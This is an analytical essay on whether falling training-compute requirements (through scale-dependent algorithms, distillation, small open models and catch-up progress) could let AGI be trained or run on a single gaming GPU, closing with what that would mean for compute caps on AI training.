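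Better data is also a poor explanation for the 22,000-fold figure. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted fixed collections of text, and Byrnes points out that better training data helps only slightly with that. Better data more plausibly explains higher benchmark scores. Ho thinks data and scale-dependent improvements were both important, but he isn't sure they fully account for the measured progress. He considers data the better explanation for the year before he wrote, when models improved without much growth in training compute.

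The line between data and algorithms is also unclear. AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, produced its own training data through self-play, and most people would call that a better algorithm. Other cases are ambiguous because developers don't publish enough. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. A commenter on Byrnes's essay cited this as a large gain without distillation or artificial data. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books, although DeepMind might also have had better methods that it kept secret.

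### Matching GPT-2 for $73

One well-documented example is the cost of training a model to match GPT-2, which fell by a factor of nearly 600 in seven years. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 Google chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model with nanochat, his small open-source program for training language models, that slightly exceeded GPT-2's average score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. The training took three hours on eight H100 chips and cost about $73.

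Byrnes suggests that this might break down as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisation for the machine) × 8 (better data) = 600

The hardware figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year. The other figures are guesses, used to check whether his account could explain the total. His guess about data is plausible because GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational material, which is good preparation for these tests. In March 2026, contributors to nanochat switched to another text collection and cut the training time from 2.8 hours to 2.0.

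The optimisation factor is more doubtful. A commenter noted that Google's chips were already known for running large calculations at close to full speed, which would have left less room for improvement.

Only better algorithms and better data reduce the number of operations needed. In Byrnes's breakdown, they account for a factor of 40, or 1.7 a year. Hernandez and Brown found about the same rate for image recognition, but Ho's best guess is much higher, at a factor of ten a year.

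An RTX 5090 could do the same training in about five days if it used its capacity as efficiently as the H100s did. But GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the card 15,000 years, and how soon better methods could cut that to one year depends heavily on how fast they improve.

| Yearly saving | Basis | Time until the run takes one RTX 5090 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Ho's best guess for all training | 4 years |
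| 2.7 times | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate | 10 years |
| 1.7 times | Algorithms and data in Byrnes's breakdown of nanochat | 18 years |
| 1.3 times | Byrnes's estimate for core algorithms alone | 37 years |

These times hold only if progress continues at the same rate and the savings are as large on one card as in a data centre. They also leave out any compute that a larger model uses to produce the training data.

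## Whether the savings exist without large training runs

A new method can cut the compute needed for training tenfold in a data centre but hardly at all on a gaming card. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that most savings of the past decade were of this kind. If they are right, headline rates of three- or tenfold savings a year are a poor guide to how soon AGI could fit on a few chips. The group, based mainly at MIT, revised many of its figures in November 2026, and the numbers below are the revised ones unless stated otherwise.

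### Two lines with different slopes

The group trained Transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the removable loss fell with compute along a nearly straight line for each type, but the Transformer's line was steeper, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore cut the removable loss by 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM.

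Because of this difference, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute it uses, C. By the formula for scale-dependent improvements, the gain is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The table uses the two slopes to extrapolate from the gain the group found at about 10¹⁵ FLOP.

| Compute used by the Transformer | Time on one RTX 5090 at peak speed | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Gain |
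|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 5 seconds | 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 8 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 80 minutes | 10²⁰ FLOP | 100 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 days | 7 × 10²² FLOP | 700 |
| 10²² FLOP | 18 months | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,000 |

Every row describes the same invention, which is how bigger training runs alone can look like steady algorithmic progress.

The measured rate therefore depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. If mixture-of-experts is assumed to save a factor of two at every size, their efficiency doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

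### Taking a modern Transformer apart

To find out how much the smaller inventions had contributed, the group replaced the modern parts of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is an easy target, equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

Each layer of the network has a step that keeps its internal numbers within a manageable range. Moving that step earlier in the layer improved efficiency by 87%, the largest gain. A better way of encoding each token's position added 44%, and a better activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, added 17%. Adjusting the weights with AdamW instead of a simpler method saved a factor of 1.67. Changing how the size of the adjustments varies during training made less than 5% difference.

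These gains don't multiply. When the group reverted four parts at once, they expected to lose a factor of 3.55 but lost a factor of only 1.33. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gives a saving of 21.7 times, but the measured saving was 7.9 times. The group compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

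The group couldn't test everything, so they took some figures from other research: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the 7.9 they measured, these give a total saving of about 76 times. Ho and colleagues had estimated a saving of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

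*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that also showed modest gains on a small model, a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at every size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. One of them, FlashAttention, makes chips work faster without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in FLOP may be smaller.

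### The two changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues can explain most of the missing factor by extending their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they treat as typical for a large training run in 2023. They estimate that at that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

The other large gain came from correcting the balance between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule under which a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow at similar rates. The old rule's errors mattered little in small runs but grew with the amount of compute. By the group's formula, correcting the rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²²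 FLOP. The formula gives a factor of about 130 at 10²⁶ FLOP, but that is far beyond the range for which the group uses it.

The two changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 1,309. Improvements that work equally well at every size add a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. The two scale-dependent changes therefore supplied 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. The group suggests that better data, many small inventions or errors in the slopes could explain why its total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000.

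The 88% may even be too low. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that mixture-of-experts designs probably also save more in larger runs. It cites one estimate of a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP and another of twentyfold at 10²⁰, instead of the group's constant factor of two. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post about the research, explained that many comparisons miss this because they give both designs the same amount of text for each parameter in use, while a mixture-of-experts model needs several times more.

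### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments were very small. The group measured scaling in Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the original runs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs below 10¹⁷. The first version of the research extrapolated the curves to about 10²³ FLOP. The latest version extrapolates to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is still about 10,000 times the compute of the largest run.

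At that distance, small errors in the slopes change the total a lot. When the group made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller and held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every recalculation, so the conclusion that scale matters is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

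The slopes could also be wrong because nobody has tuned LSTMs as carefully as Transformers. Researchers long believed the simpler alternative to AdamW was much worse for training Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. If better settings exist for large LSTMs, part of the Transformer's advantage would disappear. The group acknowledges this and notes that researchers took years to find the best way to scale Transformers.

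Epoch AI adds that the slopes might change with scale. The lines are straight up to 10¹⁸ FLOP but might not stay straight beyond that, and nobody has repeated the comparison with much larger runs.

The research covers only pretraining. Nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale, but Forethought thinks they probably grow with it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen successful attempts only if the model sometimes succeeds, and small models may never solve a hard problem. If so, reinforcement learning, one of the biggest recent improvements, would have been almost useless for a model as weak as GPT-2.

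### What small developers have gained

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with small budgets have gained far less from better algorithms than headline rates suggest. They estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have reduced the compute needed at 10¹⁶ FLOP by only a factor of 20, while hardware improved about 32-fold over ten years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises the group's earlier results as efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over ten years, these rates compound to about 58-fold and 9,500-fold.

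This weakens the case for hardware-light AGI less than it seems to, because 10¹⁶ FLOP is a very small training run. An RTX 5090 could do it in under a minute at its theoretical peak. In a year at that rate, it could do 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the budget at which the group estimates a saving of 3,360 times. Someone who owns a gaming card and is willing to wait a year can therefore already get most of the Transformer's advantage.

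An improvement that helps mainly between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP is a harder problem for that person. Suppose a future method changes the slope of the curve as much as the Transformer did, and a company finds that it cuts the compute needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by a factor of 100. In a year-long run on a gaming card, the same method would cut compute by a factor of only 2.4. Anyone who used the company's figure to predict when AGI would fit on the card would be far too optimistic.

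Some improvements help small training runs more than large ones. Forethought cites research showing that removing low-quality text from the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that less should be removed as compute grows, until removing any hurts. In Patel and Han's small runs, better data also saved more compute than better network designs, so a hobbyist may have gained more from work on selecting text than from work on the network.

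*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more optimistic about small budgets. In its model, developers who spend little eventually catch up with the frontier, because cheaper hardware and better methods keep helping them. The model assumes that each improvement saves equally at every scale, but the paper argues that the result would hold even if savings depended on scale, because that would have the same effect as faster growth in the leaders' spending. Catching up would also take longer if companies kept their best methods secret. The result concerns the long run and gives little reason to expect small developers to catch up soon.

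Scale dependence would also make limits on training runs more effective. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement's drafters also wanted to restrict AI research, because they expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year. If much of that fall happens only in larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer without restrictions on research.

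### Where developers looked

Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because those were the methods they were looking for. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes this argument after first describing an extreme form of scale dependence,

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 100 changes nothing while T stays at 10, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 as well brings capability to 10,000. In such a world, no amount of research would produce AGI on a small machine.

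The appendix then questions whether the past shows that we live in that world. While compute was growing several-fold a year, companies had good reason to look for methods that would work well on their next, bigger cluster, and little reason to look for ones that made the best use of a small machine. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever their circumstances reward. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

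The argument is plausible, but it shows only that the historical record is a poor guide, not that good methods for small runs exist. Epoch AI takes the opposite view, that such methods are probably hard to find because otherwise somebody would have found them. For many years, university researchers have had strong reasons to look, although they have had far less money than the companies.

Developers short of compute offer a partial test. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic, an AI start-up without a huge cluster, improved its training recipe. The resulting model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, at predicting unseen text, but used about a fiftieth of the training compute. The run took about half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost roughly $500,000. A hundred H100s running at their theoretical peak could finish it in less than three weeks, so a small organisation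 could manage it, but a single RTX 5090 would need more than 20 years.

Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to the network, the training method and the data. This supports the idea that people who are short of compute find savings that richer companies have missed or kept secret. Part of the gain comes from a narrower aim, since the company chose data that favours programming and AI research over subjects such as local news. The comparison also measures only how well the models predict text before any reinforcement learning, so it does not show how well they would do whole tasks.

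In an earlier case, Josephson notes, the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model used 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 had used 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But the methods that helped V3 most work best at large scale, and DeepSeek was short of compute only by the standards of the biggest companies. Its success shows that a developer with a moderately sized cluster can save a great deal of compute, but it is little evidence of what one could do with a few cards.

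### Measuring progress every few months

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of algorithmic progress but thinks the effect is small for estimates made inside AI companies. He asks whether AI could keep improving its own algorithms while hardware stays fixed, and the predicted strength of that feedback loop depends partly on these estimates.

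The error is large when researchers measure a method's gain only after training runs have grown a thousandfold since its invention. In one of Davidson's hypothetical examples, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers who measured the gain only at the larger scale would credit the design with a saving that came largely from bigger computers.

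A company that compares each new model with the previous one makes a much smaller error. Davidson illustrates this with another set of invented numbers. In 2025, the company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026, it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and works out that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. The measured gain is

10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

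To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company would also train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that one. The gain with compute held fixed is then

(2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5

The usual method would have overstated the saving by a third, a small error compared with the other uncertainties in these estimates. The conclusion also holds if the new algorithms have a larger advantage in slope, equal to that of Transformers over LSTMs. In that case, tripling the compute would raise the gain by a factor of 1.5, and the fixed-compute figure would be 2.2. A thousandfold increase in compute, by contrast, would raise the gain by a factor of 15.

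Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and he calls on them to publish the figures needed to check. His argument also doesn't apply to most published estimates, which compare models many years and several orders of magnitude apart.

Davidson's example fixes the compute budget at 10²⁵ FLOP, which an RTX 5090 would need 1,500 years to perform. So even if he is right, a company could keep improving its algorithms quickly in a data centre that never grew, while hardly any of the improvements helped someone with one card. In his example, the gain rises from 2.5 to 3.3 when compute triples. If it fell at the same rate in smaller runs, the new algorithms would do worse than the old ones on a gaming card running for a year. The numbers are invented, so this isn't a prediction, but Davidson says that many real methods have small or even negative benefits at small scale.

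### The unknown curve of a new paradigm

All these measurements compare one kind of language model with another or with its immediate predecessor. A new paradigm would have its own curve of performance against training compute, and nobody knows how high or how steep it would be. Byrnes's claim that about 2 × 10²² FLOP would be enough to train an AGI requires performance to be very good already at that amount of compute, however steep the curve is. If a new paradigm overtook language models only at 10²⁷ FLOP, it would bring no savings for small developers, even if its curve were steep.

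The human brain provides a single point on such a curve. The lower estimates of the brain's speed put that point at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP for a childhood and early adulthood. One point doesn't determine the slope, so a brain-like system given a tenth of that compute might think slightly more slowly, or it might never learn to talk.

Past gains came mostly from two changes, and people have drawn opposite lessons from this. One commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took it to mean that software improvements alone would have little effect once hardware stopped growing. Another replied that if two changes produced nearly all the progress, nobody could say what a third might do. Gundlach and colleagues lean partly towards the second view, suggesting that future progress may depend on fundamentally new designs because small refinements have added so little. This fits Byrnes's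 expectation that the big savings will come from a different algorithm. But the one new design they studied, the Transformer, helped people with large computers most, and two changes are far too few to establish a rule.

Scale dependence may also affect who finds the new paradigm. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method could perform worse than existing ones in small tests but outperform them in large ones, so someone with little compute might discard it. Conversely, Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that what leading companies now call a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which few outsiders can afford.

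A hobbyist with one of today's cards would hardly have noticed the savings from correcting the balance of data and model size, one of the two big changes of the past. Those savings are almost nothing at 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes the card five days. The other change, the Transformer, has an eightfold advantage over LSTMs that shows up at 10¹⁵ FLOP, after a few seconds, provided that somebody has already worked out how to build and train one.

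## What small models can do and how much they owe to large ones

AGI could need little hardware from the start, or it could need little only after someone has used far more to build a first version that others can copy. Small language models are the most direct evidence on this question. The best ones run on a single gaming graphics card and match leading models from less than a year earlier on many tests, but much of their ability may come from larger models.

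### What fits on one card

Epoch AI compared the models that fit on an RTX 5090 with the best models of any size, using data up to August 2025. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on a combined index of benchmarks, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024.

The next generation of small models did about as well. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports scores on an updated version of that index, which the company compiles from its own tests of AI models. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at its low setting.

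In August, Qwen3.8 27B reached 52. As Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, points out, that was one point behind two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The best models of any kind had scored 59 and 60 in July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The 753-billion-parameter model, GLM-5.2, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, by the reckoning of yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

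| Small model | Date | Frontier model with a similar score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | July 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Qwen3.5 27B | April 2026 | GPT-5 (medium), August 2025 | Up to 8 months |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | GPT-5.4, about March 2026 | About 5 months |

At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3.8 27B takes up 54 gigabytes, too much for an RTX 5090. One compressed version, *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2*, uses about 2.5 bits per parameter and takes up 10 gigabytes, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte card with room for long documents. In its maker's own tests, it answered one fewer question correctly than a more precise version on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and did no worse on tests of common sense or programming.

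Small models have weaknesses that a single score can hide. On a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, against −10 for GPT-5 at the medium setting. Artificial Analysis links this to size, since a larger model has more room for facts. Qwen3.8 27B is also slow. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, it wrote 128 million tokens to complete the current version of the index. An RTX 5090 working on one answer at a time would take about two weeks to produce that many. The current version has harder tests, and the model scores only 20 on it, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

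Small models do slightly worse on another index. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives a model of similar size 144 points, on a scale where Epoch AI set GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, at 130. The best model now has 173. The gap can be much wider on long tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, the Qwen model started with $500 and ended with $463, while the best model ended with $16,843.

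### How distillation works

In distillation, developers give a large model, the teacher, many questions and record its answers, usually with the reasoning written out. Where a program can check the answers, they throw away the wrong ones. They then train a smaller model, the student, to predict the recorded answers token by token, as it would learn from human text. They may follow this with reinforcement learning.

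Developers who have the teacher's weights can also record the probability it gives to every possible next token. The usual loss counts only the token that actually came next. With the teacher's probabilities, the loss on one token becomes

loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token i. Suppose a sentence ends with the word "sofa", and the teacher gave "sofa" a probability of 50%, "chair" 30% and "bed" 15%. A student that sees only the sentence learns that "sofa" came next. A student trained on the probabilities also learns that "chair" and "bed" would have fitted, so it gets more out of each example.

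When a small model never solves a hard problem, reinforcement learning can't help, but the model can still learn from a larger model's solution.

The effect can be large, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained the same 32-billion-parameter base on answers from R1, its much larger reasoning model, and the resulting model scored 62% in January 2025. Another version, s1-32B, reached 60% after researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained it on only 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model.

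This last step needs little compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on a billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which an RTX 5090 could do in 11 days at its theoretical peak. But pretraining the student on ten trillion tokens takes 10,000 times as much compute, and somebody also has to train the teacher.

A distilled model is good evidence that AGI could run on little hardware, because it shows that a small network can hold abilities that first appeared in a larger one. It is weak evidence that anyone could create AGI without a large computer, because it was trained on a larger model's answers, and no model can yet supply training answers for the abilities that today's best models lack.

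It is hard to tell how much today's small models depend on larger teacher models, because developers seldom publish their full methods. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B alongside a larger model. Alibaba therefore had a stronger teacher available, but that doesn't prove it used one. Even developers who avoid distillation train on web pages that now include a lot of AI-written text.

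### Puzzle solvers trained without a teacher

A few small models have done surprisingly well without help from a large one. The best-known ones solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule changes them. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore laboratory Sapient, introduced a network with 27 million parameters, a thousandth as many as Qwen3.8 27B. The network learned from about 1,000 puzzles, with no pretraining on text, and scored 41% on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested the network on hidden puzzles. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1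 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Wang and colleagues attributed the result to a design inspired by the brain, in which one part of the network plans slowly and another works out details quickly. ARC Prize replaced this design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and lost only about five percentage points. Training the model to revise its answer repeatedly mattered much more. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.

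Most of what the model learned was specific to the test. Its training data included the example grids, though not the solutions, for the 400 puzzles in the test. When ARC Prize trained it on those puzzles alone, it still scored 31%. To answer a puzzle, the model receives only the new grid and a code identifying the puzzle, and it has learned during training which rule goes with which code. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training data, whereas a person can solve a new one on sight.

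Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reduced the idea to a Tiny Recursive Model with 7 million parameters and two layers. It keeps the question x, its current answer y and a set of working notes z, and repeatedly applies the same small network f:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

The model repeats this cycle three times in each round, for up to 16 rounds. This makes its two layers equivalent to 42 in each round, so a tiny network can carry out a long calculation. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. After training on 1,000 difficult sudokus, it solved 87% of 423,000 others. A version with four layers solved only 80%, probably because a larger network can more easily memorise so few examples.

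The research won the top paper award in the 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But the model is as narrow as its predecessor. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that its accuracy fell to zero without the correct code identifying each puzzle. About 11 percentage points of its score came from a vote among its answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle.

The model also took more computation to train than its size suggests. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) puts its training at more than 48 hours on four H100s. That is at least eight times the chip-hours Karpathy used to match GPT-2, which has about 200 times as many parameters. Even at its theoretical peak, an RTX 5090 would need over five weeks for the same training, though a hobbyist willing to wait could still do it.

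General models have since overtaken these specialists. Qwen3.8 27B scores 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Epoch AI figures listed by Enterprise DNA, an online directory of AI models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, a general model released in November 2026, passes its work through the same layers repeatedly, as the puzzle solvers do. It shares first place among open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a German-language comparison. The puzzle solvers may therefore have been useful in showing that repeated calculation can replace parameters, but they are little evidence that small networks can learn general intelligence by themselves.

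### Learning language from a child's share of words

Language is a broader test than coloured grids. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear by the age of 13. The best entries did about as well on grammar tests as models trained on thousands of times as much text.

In one entry, Inar Timiryasov and Jean-Loup Tastet trained several small models on ten million words, then distilled them into an even smaller model by training it on their combined predictions. The smaller model did better than the models it learned from, so distillation can help even without a large model to copy. The gain was modest compared with what DeepSeek got from R1.

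In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and two years. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

These experiments weaken the claim that learning a language takes trillions of words. They provide much less evidence about reasoning or knowledge of the world. A model can learn which sentences are grammatical without understanding them, and none of these models could do a job or hold a conversation as well as a school-age child. Supporting the stronger claim that AGI could need little hardware would take a system that learns reasoning and knowledge of the world just as efficiently.

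### How fast others catch up

If AGI is expensive at first, how soon it becomes cheap depends on how quickly developers can reduce the compute needed to match it. Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers who are behind can borrow from those ahead.

The highest published estimate, a 60-fold yearly saving in training compute, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute and release dates. The slopes ranged from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold saving a year, with a weighted average of 57-fold and a median of 16-fold. For the following year, Scher expected a 20-fold saving,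 with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Comparing two Alibaba models helps explain these numbers. Qwen3 30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5 72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on most tests. Part of its advantage came from learning to reason in writing, and the two were about equally good after pretraining alone. The newer model used more compute to run because it wrote much longer answers, so comparing training compute alone can miss a rise in inference compute.

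One commenter objected that the result was mostly due to two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for weaker methods with enormous amounts of compute, so later models could match them with far less compute even if the best methods had hardly improved. Scher repeated the calculation without the two models and got an average of 44-fold, with the median still at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that they weren't the main cause, but remained worried that removing so little data changed the average so much. Scher agreed that newer models might also look more efficient because their developers train them to do well on the benchmarks.

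Scher and the commenter ended up making similar forecasts. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp had taken 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher expected that a year later, in September 2026, a model could match its score on the index with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 times less, while the commenter expected 3 × 10²³, or 13 times less. The forecasts are hard to check now because the tests in the index have changed. Still, even the commenter, who was sceptical of the method, expected a reduction of more than tenfold. The older figure of threefold a year, which covers only pretraining, is therefore probably too low an estimate of how fast the compute needed to match a benchmark score falls.

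### From a data centre to a gaming card

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A run of 10²¹ FLOP would take an RTX 5090 about eight weeks at its theoretical peak. The difference is six orders of magnitude, so if catch-up progress cuts the compute by a factor of r each year, the time until a card can do it is

years = 6 / log₁₀ r

| Yearly saving | Basis | Years | Date |
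|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Scher's range | 19.9 | 2046 |
| 3 times | Older estimates for pretraining | 12.6 | 2039 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 6 | 2032 |
| 20 times | Scher's expectation | 4.6 | 2031 |
| 60 times | Scher's weighted average | 3.4 | 2030 |
| 200 times | High end of Scher's range | 2.6 | 2029 |

The projection is for a capability that already exists. For AGI, it can start only when somebody builds the first one. If that happened in 2032 and took 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, as the updated compute-centred forecast implied, the requirement would take another 8.5 years to fall to 10²¹ FLOP if it shrank tenfold a year, and nearly 18 years if it shrank threefold a year.

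The trend could also stop well before it reaches one card. With 10²¹ FLOP, a developer can train a model with 3 billion parameters on about 56 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what is typically used to train small models now. Such a model would have little room for facts, and most facts would be missing from its training data. Size already seems to matter for factual knowledge, since Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 on it, while a 397-billion-parameter model from the same family scored −30. An AI could look facts up, but it would still need to understand what it found, and nobody knows how few parameters that takes.

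Some past efficiency gains can happen only once. Teaching models to reason before answering made newer models look far more efficient than older ones, but developers have now made that change. Distillation will also bring smaller gains if small models get close to the limit of what they can hold, or if companies stop outsiders from training on their models' outputs. The MIT-led experiments also found that the largest design improvements of the past decade saved much less compute in small training runs than in large ones, so a rate of improvement measured between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP may not hold down to 10²¹.

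Recent small models give mixed evidence on whether progress is slowing. Artificial Analysis's *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* uses a separate scale, the Progress Index. On it, Qwen3.8 27B scored 49 points more than Gemma 4 31B, which Google had released four months earlier. By late November, the two best small models were only a few points above Qwen3.8 27B. Three months is too short to show that a trend has ended, but the fastest rates in the table would be hard to sustain with many such pauses.

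For these reasons, the projections at 60- and 200-fold are hard to believe when extended over six orders of magnitude. It seems safer to guess that training a model equal to today's largest on one card is a decade or more away, and it may never be possible with the current kind of learning algorithm. Running such a model on one card is likely to be possible much sooner, because once the large model exists, distillation can transfer most of its ability to a smaller one.

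### What this means for limits on hardware

Some proposals for controlling AI depend on training needing a lot of compute. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, describes a system in which governments ban training runs above a compute limit. They would also gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories produce them, and restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training.

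A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the agreement that Forethought discusses, would block a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. Without restrictions on research, developers could get under the cap after 6.3 years if the compute required fell threefold a year, 3 years if it fell tenfold, or 1.7 years if it fell sixtyfold. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make a published method secret again.

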